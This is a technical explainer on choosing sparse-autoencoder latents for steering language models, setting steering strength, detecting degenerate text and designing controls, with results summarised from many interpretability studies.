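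The output score is the only part of this pipeline that tests cause and effect, and removing it made little difference. This surprised the researchers, since a latent can track a topic without influencing it. They also compared the pipeline's latents with random ones, taking the labels for both groups from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents and their labels. The pipeline's latents steered better even without the output score, so better labels can't be the whole explanation, and the pipeline was also finding latents that steer better.

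This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who conclude that activity is a poor guide to which latents steer well. Much of the conflict comes from a difference in thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen used a very low threshold, at which the AxBench scores of Arad and colleagues rose by only 7% at layer 31 and 27% at layer 20. Arad and colleagues got their large gains from much stricter filtering.

Arad and colleagues measured a latent's activity at its most active token in each passage, while Jørgensen and Hansen required a latent to be active on at least one token in twenty across a whole post. A latent that responds only to the word "primary" would rarely pass the second test. Selecting latents that stay active throughout a discussion may therefore remove most of the word detectors without any causal test. This is a guess, since neither team compared the two measures directly.

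The latents chosen at layer 17 still steered the model, even though that layer is in the first half of the model, where output scores are mostly near zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a layer 17 latent labelled "alcohol" and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. This kind of effect appears over several sentences, so a test of the first token after "In my experience," could easily miss it. A low output score is therefore better evidence against a latent in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

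### Choosing by contrast or by outcome

Many goals, such as getting more correct answers, have no latent label to search for. A common approach is to collect good and bad examples and pick the latents whose activity differs most between them.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, do this with the model's own answers. They record each latent's activity $z_i$ while the model is generating and correlate it with the outcome $y$, such as whether the answer was correct:

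$$r_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

For answers of several tokens, the method uses the latent's highest value in the answer. The main version selects the most positively correlated latent at each layer. From the last prompt token onwards, it adds that latent's decoder direction, scaled by the latent's average value on successful answers. Another version also tests each selected latent on held-out examples and drops any that don't improve the results.

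In Gemma-2 2B, the main version raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it raised the refusal rate from 46.6% to 73.8%. The HarmBench result had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across five runs, probably because there were only 108 examples. Editing only the model's best latent gave 53.0% on MMLU and no improvement on HarmBench. Most of the benefit therefore came from editing many layers at once, which makes it harder to tell what any one latent did.

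The gain on MMLU could have come from better formatting, since many of the chosen latents concerned punctuation or code. Cho and colleagues removed all of these, 11 out of 25, and kept 89% of the gain. As another control, they edited randomly chosen latents, and accuracy fell to 6.3%, which they describe as comparable to chance. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so the random edits must have prevented valid answers much of the time. This control shows that arbitrary edits across all layers are destructive, but it doesn't show how much better choosing latents by correlation is than a harmless choice.

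Even a strong correlation between a latent and a behavior doesn't mean that editing the latent will change the behavior. A latent that is active on easy questions will correlate with correct answers, but turning it up won't make hard questions easier. Suppressing latents that correlate with failure is riskier. When Cho and colleagues did this at every layer, accuracy on one set of questions about social bias fell from 75.4% to 12.2%.

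*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient computed from activations with the actual effect of steering. Among latents chosen for having the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect. It also had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of the latent–outcome pairs, depending on the setting. Attribution, which estimates the effect of a small change in a latent (usually from the model's gradients), had the right sign in all 380 pairs.

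Selecting latents by contrast can also pick out ones that track vocabulary instead of the intended behaviour. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) cites a study in which many latents that researchers had selected this way as representing reasoning turned out to track particular words.

### Neighbours of the top-ranked latents

Contrast-based methods often combine a hundred or more latents, taking the top $k$ by some score. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether these are the best $k$. They tried four scores, including differences in average activity and in how often a latent is active, on three tasks: sentiment, toxicity reduction, and conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge.

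As $k$ rose from 100 to 1,500, performance improved at first, then levelled off or fell. In another test, the researchers kept the top 50 latents and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original top 100, so the ranking isn't optimal, but some would be expected to win if latents around those ranks were about equally useful. The test also doesn't provide a way to find a better set in advance.

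Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one broad concept among several narrower latents, some of which get low scores. As evidence, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the hidden state, and compared its direction with the latents' decoder directions. Similarity fell quickly down the ranking, but a few low-ranked latents still pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. That fits their explanation, though they didn't steer with those latents separately.

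Their selection method starts with the top-ranked latents, without using the probe. It then adds the latents from a wider pool whose decoder directions are most similar to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less similar additions less weight. With $k$ held fixed, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2 2B, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity in Llama.

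Latents with similar directions don't necessarily have similar meanings. For a latent labelled as anger, the method added one for profanity, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20. For a latent about differing perspectives in relationships, it added one about programming errors, at 0.44. Either the labels are poor or the similarity reflects something other than meaning. The small improvements may be worthwhile for someone who only cares about the outcome, but editing a hundred latents, some with unrelated labels, loses much of the appeal of editing a single latent that a person can name.

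### Do more interpretable latents steer better?

If easily explained latents also steered better, label quality could be a quick way to choose which latents to edit. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict each latent's activity from its label, and steering with AxBench, then compared the two rankings.

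The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 latents active per token, and was near zero or slightly negative for the densest. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference once they had selected latents with their own pipeline.

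These figures are averages over 100 latents per SAE. They can help someone choose between SAEs, but they don't show whether better-explained latents within the same SAE steer better.

Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to select latents, based on how much turning one up changes the model's confidence. In the setting they used, the score is simply the change in the log probability of the most likely next token:

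$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{base}}^{\max} - \log p_{\text{steered}}^{\max}$$

They keep latents with large changes in either direction. Their AxBench scores were 13 to 41% higher than with the output score, depending on the model, but they tried several subsets for each SAE and reported the best, which favours the method. The paper is also inconsistent about the other latents, which are left unchanged in the main text but set to zero in the appendix. If they were set to zero, the score would also include the damage from deleting most of the hidden state. And since the score doesn't depend on which token becomes likely, it doesn't distinguish a useful latent from one that makes the model confidently repeat nonsense.

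Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering from this selection. Interpretability therefore doesn't predict how much selection will help. They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, but they didn't correlate interpretability with final steering scores. SAEs that already steered well tended to be more interpretable and had less room to improve in percentage terms. The result doesn't rule out a link between interpretability and steering among the latents that steer best.

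### Whether a latent has the same effect everywhere

All these methods give each latent a single score, which assumes that the latent does roughly the same thing in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested that assumption with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take up to 64 contexts where a latent is active, set it to zero in each, and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change. They measure the change from the unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison.

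Each context gives one vector of changes, $\Delta_a$. If a latent has a consistent effect, these vectors point the same way, and their average similarity is close to 1:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

When $C$ is low, further tests check for other kinds of structure, such as effects that lie along one line but differ in sign, or effects that are combinations of a few shared directions.

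The team compared two groups of latents in Gemma-2 2B, after layer 12. "Value-like" latents carry stored facts, in this case which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" latents support operations whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule. The table covers value-like latents with at least eight usable contexts and all the selected pointer-like latents.

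| Group | SAE | Latents | One stable direction | A few shared directions or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Value-like | Matryoshka (a TopK variant) | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |
| Pointer-like | All three | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |

Almost no latents in either group had one stable direction, and most of the rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns. The pointer-like latents were still important. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so it can be essential without having a fixed effect on the output.

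The result is only limited evidence against steering. Hoang and colleagues removed latents at their natural values, whereas steering usually makes a much larger change, which might overwhelm differences between contexts. Their test also compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a latent could reliably raise "France" and still fail because its effects on other words vary. The value-like group was also very broad. For the ReLU SAE, it included 12,900 of about 65,000 latents, far more than one would expect to be about countries. Finally, the study covers one layer of one small model. That layer is near the middle, where Arad and colleagues also found few latents with clear effects on the output. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a test on one neutral prompt.

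### An order of checks and what they cost

It makes sense to run the cheap checks on many candidates and the expensive ones on the few that remain.

1. **Collect candidates.** Searching published labels costs nothing if the SAE is on a site such as Neuronpedia. With good and bad outputs to compare, Cho and colleagues' whole procedure took about nine minutes on one GPU for 4,000 examples. They give 100 examples as the minimum and 4,000 as enough for stable results. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, including the steering tests, took up to 24 hours per forum on a machine with H100 GPUs in most cases.

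2. **Read the tokens that each decoder direction promotes.** This takes one matrix multiplication per latent and no runs of the model. In later layers, a list unrelated to the goal is a good reason to drop a candidate. The weights may also help with choosing a strength: *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that latents with many similar decoder directions nearby need a smaller push to change refusals. That isn't necessarily an advantage, since the push also overlaps with all those neighbours.

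3. **Compute the output score.** Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per latent, so 50 candidates take five minutes, but all 16,000 or so latents in one of their SAEs would take more than a day. In later layers a strict threshold is reasonable. In earlier ones, a latent that closely matches the topic deserves a longer test even if it scores near zero.

4. **Repeat the test on real prompts.** Eight or more prompts from the intended use, each run with and without the edit, will show whether the effect is consistent. For a candidate found by correlation, it is also worth trying the opposite sign. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a direction that seemed to have exactly zero effect because the experimenters had pushed it the wrong way.

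5. **Generate full answers and grade them.** Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs to test 100 latents at six strengths, plus about $5 for the judge model. That is roughly 9 to 14 minutes and five cents per latent. The answers should cover the strengths that someone actually plans to use, because a label that fits at one strength may not fit at another, a problem that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines.

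## Setting the strength and noticing when text breaks down

Even a well-chosen latent can have no effect at one strength and produce gibberish at another. Knowing the unit of strength helps in finding the values in between. Studies use at least three units, so a strength of 8 can mean different things in different studies.

### Units and how to convert them

The basic quantity is the distance the edit moves the hidden state. Adding $c\,d_f$ moves it by $|c|\,\lVert d_f\rVert$. Clamping the latent to $\alpha$ moves it by $|\alpha - z_f|\,\lVert d_f\rVert$, which is $|\alpha|\,\lVert d_f\rVert$ wherever the latent is inactive. If the SAE's decoder directions have length 1, these distances reduce to $|c|$ and $|\alpha - z_f|$.

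Other studies give strength as a multiple $m$ of the latent's maximum activation $a_{\max}$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* converts multiples of 1, 2 and 5 into pushes by using the length of the decoder direction. A third unit, the relative size $r$, compares the push with the hidden state:

$$r = \frac{|c|\,\lVert d_f\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{m\,a_{\max}\,\lVert d_f\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

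*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) imitated the Golden Gate demonstration by steering Llama-3.1-8B with an Eiffel Tower latent at layer 15. The latent's maximum activation was 4.77, and the hidden state's norm was about 15.

| Raw coefficient | Multiple of maximum | Fraction of norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | The tower starts to appear |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 | Best overall score |
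| 10 | 2.1 | 0.67 | Upper end of the usable range |
| 24 to 48 | 5 to 10 | 1.6 to 3.2 | Gibberish |

The last row covers the multiples that Templeton and colleagues used for most of their Claude 3 Sonnet examples. Louapre could not explain why Claude's text didn't break down at these multiples. Part of the reason may be that a multiple of a latent's maximum doesn't measure how far the hidden state moves. If the bridge latent's maximum were 6% of the norm of Claude's hidden state, ten times the maximum would be a push of 0.6 times that norm, close to Louapre's best setting.

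Raw coefficients transfer between models even less well. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives average hidden-state norms of 1,577 for its Qwen model, 772 for Gemma and 35 for Llama, so it uses coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Norms also vary with depth and from token to token, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the norm of the hidden state at that token, which keeps $r$ the same everywhere.

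Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that the push is at right angles to the hidden state. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular push $p$ of length $r\lVert h\rVert$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert h+p\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1+r^2}, \qquad \cos(h,\,h+p) = \frac{h\cdot(h+p)}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h+p\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

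The cosine follows because $h\cdot p = 0$, which leaves $\lVert h\rVert^2$ in the numerator. With a push of 1,000 and Qwen's average norm of 1,577, $r$ is 0.63, so the hidden state should become 1.18 times as long and turn by about 32 degrees.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a measured norm ratio of 1.57 instead. The average norm of 1,577 came from the prompt, but the norm at the generated tokens was only about 840. With that norm, $r$ is 1.19, the turn is 50 degrees, and the predicted ratio is 1.55, close to the measurement. Massive activations at the chat template's opening tokens may have inflated the prompt average. The norm should therefore come from the tokens that the edit will affect.

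The angle matters because each later layer normalises its input, so the direction of the hidden state affects these layers more than its length does. When the combined state is rescaled to the original length, the original state has a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and the push has a weight of $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. These weights are 0.87 and 0.50 at $r = 0.57$, but 0.32 and 0.95 at $r = 3$. Above $r = 3$, a stronger push adds very little of the concept and mainly removes what remains of the original state.

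### From no effect to nonsense

Louapre tried coefficients from 0 to about 15 on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and its ability to follow instructions fell abruptly. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings like "E E E E". At the best setting, 8.5, the model scored about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency, each out of 2.

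Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this pattern with a simplified model. They assume that every text and every next token belongs to exactly one concept, and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. They steer with the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the target concept. In this setting, the probability of token $z$ at strength $\alpha$ is

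$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}, \qquad \frac{d \log p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha$$

$M(z)$ is the average log probability of token $z$ after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over the model's current predictions. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high $M$, which raises the average until it exceeds the $M$ of one token after another. The probabilities of most tokens therefore rise and then fall, with unrelated tokens peaking earlier than related ones. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely. As steering towards joy became slightly too strong, a model would first use a narrower range of ordinary words and then a narrower range of joyful ones.

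The simplified model also suggests why a usable range exists. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the log probability of each token changes in proportion to $\alpha$, but the loss on ordinary text grows with $\alpha^2$. A small $\alpha$ can therefore have a noticeable effect while barely raising the loss, but doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the increase in loss. In a real transformer the loss eventually levels off, because at very high strengths normalisation leaves only the steering direction and the predictions no longer depend on the prompt.

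Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength. The share of answers containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but it sometimes dropped when punctuation became the most likely token. They did not test SAE latents, although the argument about very high strengths applies to any direction.

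Studies with SAEs show the same trade-off. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the number of answers that steering corrected rose to a peak as strength increased, then fell. The researchers sometimes chose a different strength because the peak one did worse on their side-effect checks. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that target scores kept rising with strength for all seven kinds of question tested, while fluency fell, so choosing a strength by target score alone would have damaged the text.

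The usable range also varies with the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", Louapre's model gave a good answer at a strength of 8 and gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The text written so far can matter too. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of steering fiction, found that moving from calm prose to a storm was easier than moving back.

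The best strength also depends on how many tokens are edited. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steering a random share of tokens. As that share grew, perplexity and repetition rose, and the best strength per token tended to fall. A strength tuned for generated tokens alone may therefore be too high if the edit also covers the prompt.

### Choosing a strength on held-out prompts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength that doesn't cause obvious breakdown, such as predictions that no longer depend on the prompt. Below that strength, they choose the value that gives the largest on-target effect while keeping damage within a fixed limit. For an SAE latent, relative pushes from 0.05 to 1 are a sensible range to search, with closer spacing around the point where the effect appears.

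The final score should come from prompts not used in this search. Otherwise the chosen strength will look better than it is, partly because the search favours settings that happened to score well. Louapre set aside 400 of about 800 instructions for this reason. His scores were still noisy with 50 prompts per setting. By his formula, the scores of two settings with 50 answers each must differ by about 0.39 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, or 0.14 with 400 answers each.

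*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes a stricter procedure. The researchers repeated the tuning on five random splits, kept the most common choice for each steering vector and fixed it before testing. They chose the strength with the largest difference from random vectors of the same strength. They flagged breakdown separately and did not consider it when choosing, so a "best" strength could still damage the model.

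Comparing methods by their effects at the same text quality is more useful than comparing their coefficients. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the strength at which each method reaches a target coherence, then compares how strongly each expresses the desired trait. The search only works if coherence falls steadily as strength rises, so a few points on the curve are worth checking first.

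Latents also differ in how much strength they need. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that correct themselves while steered. When they gave every latent the same strength, some turned the model's output into gibberish and others barely affected it. At the best shared strength, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 2.7% of cases, compared with 7.4% when the team calibrated each latent separately. To calibrate a latent, they searched for the strength at which a judge model scored first attempts at an average of 30 out of 100.

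That average can mislead, because most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, and hardly any may have scored near 30. The share of answers that failed is more informative than an average fluency score.

### Predicting how strong a push a latent needs

Calibrating every latent takes many runs, so a cheap prediction would help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues tested whether the decoder directions alone could provide one. They define a latent's steerability as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points:

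$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B$ is the refusal rate on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. The team tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They started with the 300 latents whose activity differed most between safety prompts and neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's predictions.

Their main measure of crowding is a latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours among the decoder directions. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and $\alpha^*$ among latents that reached the ten-point threshold. A negative value means latents in more crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients.

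| Model and layer | Latents tested | Never reached threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 (16,000-latent SAE) | 100 | 12% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 (65,000-latent SAE) | 100 | 11% | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 24 | 100 | Outputs collapsed | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | −0.327 |
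| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 | 13% | about 0.01 |

In the 9B model at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents, which suggests that steering works partly through those neighbours. The team left side effects for later work.

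Crowding helps rank latents but doesn't predict the coefficient. In the Gemma-2 conditions the team considered reliable, a regression on its three measures explained at most 7% of the variation in $\log \alpha^*$ on held-out latents. The poor fit is partly due to the coarse grid. With the smaller SAE at layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 100 latents had an $\alpha^*$ of 2, 3 or 5. A shared coefficient of 3 would have been enough for 62 of the 100, but another 26 would have looked ineffective although they needed only 5 or 10.

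The method worked poorly at the deepest layers. Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to the hidden state's norm, which was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22. They say this made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong. But their printed formula adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction, which would change a hidden state with a larger norm proportionally less. Their explanation makes sense only if the code also multiplies the coefficient by the norm. In that case, with directions of length 1, a coefficient of 3 at layer 22 would add a vector three times as long as the hidden state, instead of 4% as long. The paper also uses the symbol $\alpha_{\max}$ for both the norm and the largest coefficient tested. The published coefficients can be used to rank latents within one layer, but not to choose a steering strength elsewhere.

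The team excluded an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than five tokens, if one token occurred more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeded $e^5$, about 148. At layer 20, this removed roughly 24% of answers. Excluding that many answers can change the measured refusal rate even if steering causes no new refusals. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are refusals, and steering turns 24 of the other 60 into gibberish. Excluding those 24 leaves 40 refusals among 76 answers, so the measured refusal rate rises from 40% to 53%, which is enough to count as successful steering.

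The refusal detector, which searched for set phrases, found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. At a coefficient of 20, it agreed with the judge on only half the answers. The team reasonably concludes that missed refusals made $\alpha^*$ look too high, but excluding gibberish could make it look too low.

### What fluency measures fail to detect

Perplexity measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $q$, it is

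$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\text{unsteered}}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, q)\right)$$

High perplexity can indicate nonsense, but also successful steering, because a fluent remark about the Eiffel Tower is surprising in an answer about starting a business. In Louapre's tests, surprise correlated with fluency at −0.67 and with the presence of the concept at 0.57. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) partly solves this by giving the unsteered model a system prompt that asks for the intended behaviour before measuring surprise. It also tracks answer length, which rose from about 360 to 1,000 tokens for one method at high strengths.

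Perplexity also fails to detect loops, since a phrase that has already occurred five times is easy to predict. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report much lower perplexity for the more repetitive of two sets of answers that unsteered GPT-2 gave to everyday questions. With beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability text, the answers had a perplexity of 4.39 and a repetition score of 0.51. With a common form of random sampling, perplexity was 82.81 and repetition was 0.13.

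Repetition rules detect these loops with little compute. Louapre measured the share of three-word sequences that were repeats and found a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and following instructions. A limit of 15 identical tokens in a row detects "E E E E" but not an endlessly repeated sentence, because no token follows itself. Repetition rules also flag some legitimate lists, code and song lyrics, and they miss nonsense that never repeats. The next section describes an audit of such detectors.

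A repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely, can hide the breakdown in text without reducing the steering strength. Louapre improved fluency by using a penalty of 1.1 and making sampling less random, and McKenzie and colleagues used the same penalty. Wu and colleagues did not use one for AxBench because they thought it did not represent normal use. Usable ranges of steering strength measured with and without a penalty are therefore not directly comparable.

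Lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total, detects looser repetition, such as an answer that keeps reusing the same few words. It falls as answers get longer, so steered answers should be compared with unsteered answers of similar length. It doesn't detect incoherent text that avoids repetition, since a random list of different words would get a perfect score.

Judge models can recognise nonsense that these counts would miss, but they also make mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that rated from 0 to 10 how far an answer recovered from an off-topic start. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to answers that the judge scored 8 or more. The judge gave high scores to answers that never went off topic, answers in other languages and answers with mild contamination throughout. Louapre's judge was sometimes too literal and did not count a mention of a large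 metal structure in Paris as a reference to the Eiffel Tower.

It therefore makes sense to screen every answer with a repetition rule and perplexity, then have a judge grade a sample that includes answers that passed. Degenerate answers should stay in the total as failures.

### Latents that cause repetition

Loops can also depend on which latent is turned up, as well as how strongly. Yao and colleagues looked for latents that cause repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" to find the layers that contributed most to repeating the last word, which were in the middle and at the end of each model. They then turned up every latent in the two main layers, one at a time, and labelled it a repetition latent if the answers had a repetition score of at least 0.4. Many of the latents they found on more than one dataset concerned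 names, times or mathematics.

The table gives repetition scores for questions that ask for lists, with the full set of repetition latents turned up or switched off.

| Model and layer | Unedited | Ordinary latents up | Repetition latents up | Repetition latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

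The two groups of latents differ partly because the researchers chose the repetition latents for causing repetition when turned up. Switching them off is a better test, and it roughly halved repetition in GPT-2 but barely changed it in Gemma. The strength of the edits is also unclear. The text describes a coefficient of 1.5 to 2 times the latent's original activation, but the formula adds that coefficient times the decoder direction directly.

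Still, equal numbers of ordinary latents caused almost no extra repetition at the same setting, so some latents seem especially likely to cause it. If a latent causes loops as soon as it has any visible effect, trying another latent may work better than searching for a finer setting.

### Models that recover partway through an answer

A steered answer can also improve as it goes on. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them with unrelated latents at every generated token. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability, a latent for body positions made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. While still being steered, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

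Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models, and there were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. Recovery was most common just below the calibrated strength, where the model drifted off topic but could still write coherently. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any recovery without one. The latents for the 70B model came from an SAE trained on layer 50, but the team applied them at layer 33 because recovery was clearer there.

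Louapre noticed similar reversals, such as an answer that contained a claim to be the Eiffel Tower and then a denial, and suggested that some latents might suppress an overactive concept. A simpler explanation is that off-topic text already in the answer triggers the reversal. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the beginning of a steered answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful restart less likely.

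It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, while the steering is still active. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful beginning, 30.4 when it continued from an equally long on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. The researchers conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the recovery. However, they selected the corrected answers because they had improved, while the other two groups were new, unselected attempts, so some of the remaining gap may reflect that selection.

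Some evidence suggests that particular latents contribute to recovery. Setting 26 latents associated with off-topic answers to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% after removing similarly active random latents. Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising the recovery rate to 14.8%.

When a model recovers from steering partway through an answer, the on-target effect fades. Grading only the first 20 tokens would miss this, and a single grade for the whole answer would average the parts before and after recovery. Grading the beginning and end of long answers separately shows whether the effect lasts.

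## Checking that the chosen latent caused the change

If someone turns up a latent labelled "deception" and the model starts to lie, the edit has changed the model's behavior, but not necessarily for the reason the label suggests. There are several other possibilities, and each needs its own control. Any equally large change to the model's activations might have had the same effect, or turning up almost any latent might. The label might also fit the output only at the strength tested. And if suppressing a latent changes nothing, other latents may be compensating for it.

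| Control | Possibility it tests |
|---|---|
| The same latent at many strengths, positive and negative | The label fits only the strength tried |
| Random directions with pushes of the same size | Any disturbance this large has the effect |
| Unrelated latents with pushes of the same size | Almost any latent has the effect |
| Several latents edited together | Other latents make up for the suppressed one |

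The number of control directions limits how much a comparison can show. If the chosen latent has an effect $E$ and $K$ control directions have effects $E_1, \dots, E_K$, a simple p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : E_k \ge E\}}{K+1}$$

A latent that is no different from the $K$ controls will still beat all of them with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 9% for ten controls and 2% for fifty. Generating more answers per direction doesn't lower this probability. Testing several latents and reporting the best one makes a chance result like this more likely.

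### A second voice at another strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied all four controls in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied the stock vocabulary that small chat models use for open-ended questions about themselves, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" They picked latents that were much more active on those answers than on practical instructions, then steered by addition at every token, using decoder directions of length 1. Most tests used three introspective questions and three practical tasks: writing a tomato soup recipe, explaining a car engine and changing a flat tyre.

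One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers on which it was most active often began with "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". The model was then steered with this latent while answering eight questions about its own identity, and 96 answers were collected at each steering strength. In the table, an answer is intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words are distinct.

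| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by repetition rules | Lexical diversity (unsteered = 1) | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Suppressing the latent made disclaimers rarer, as expected from its label. Amplifying it also made them rarer, although they should have stayed common. At a strength of +500, the model wrote as a philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were intact, and most of the others repeated the same few phrases.

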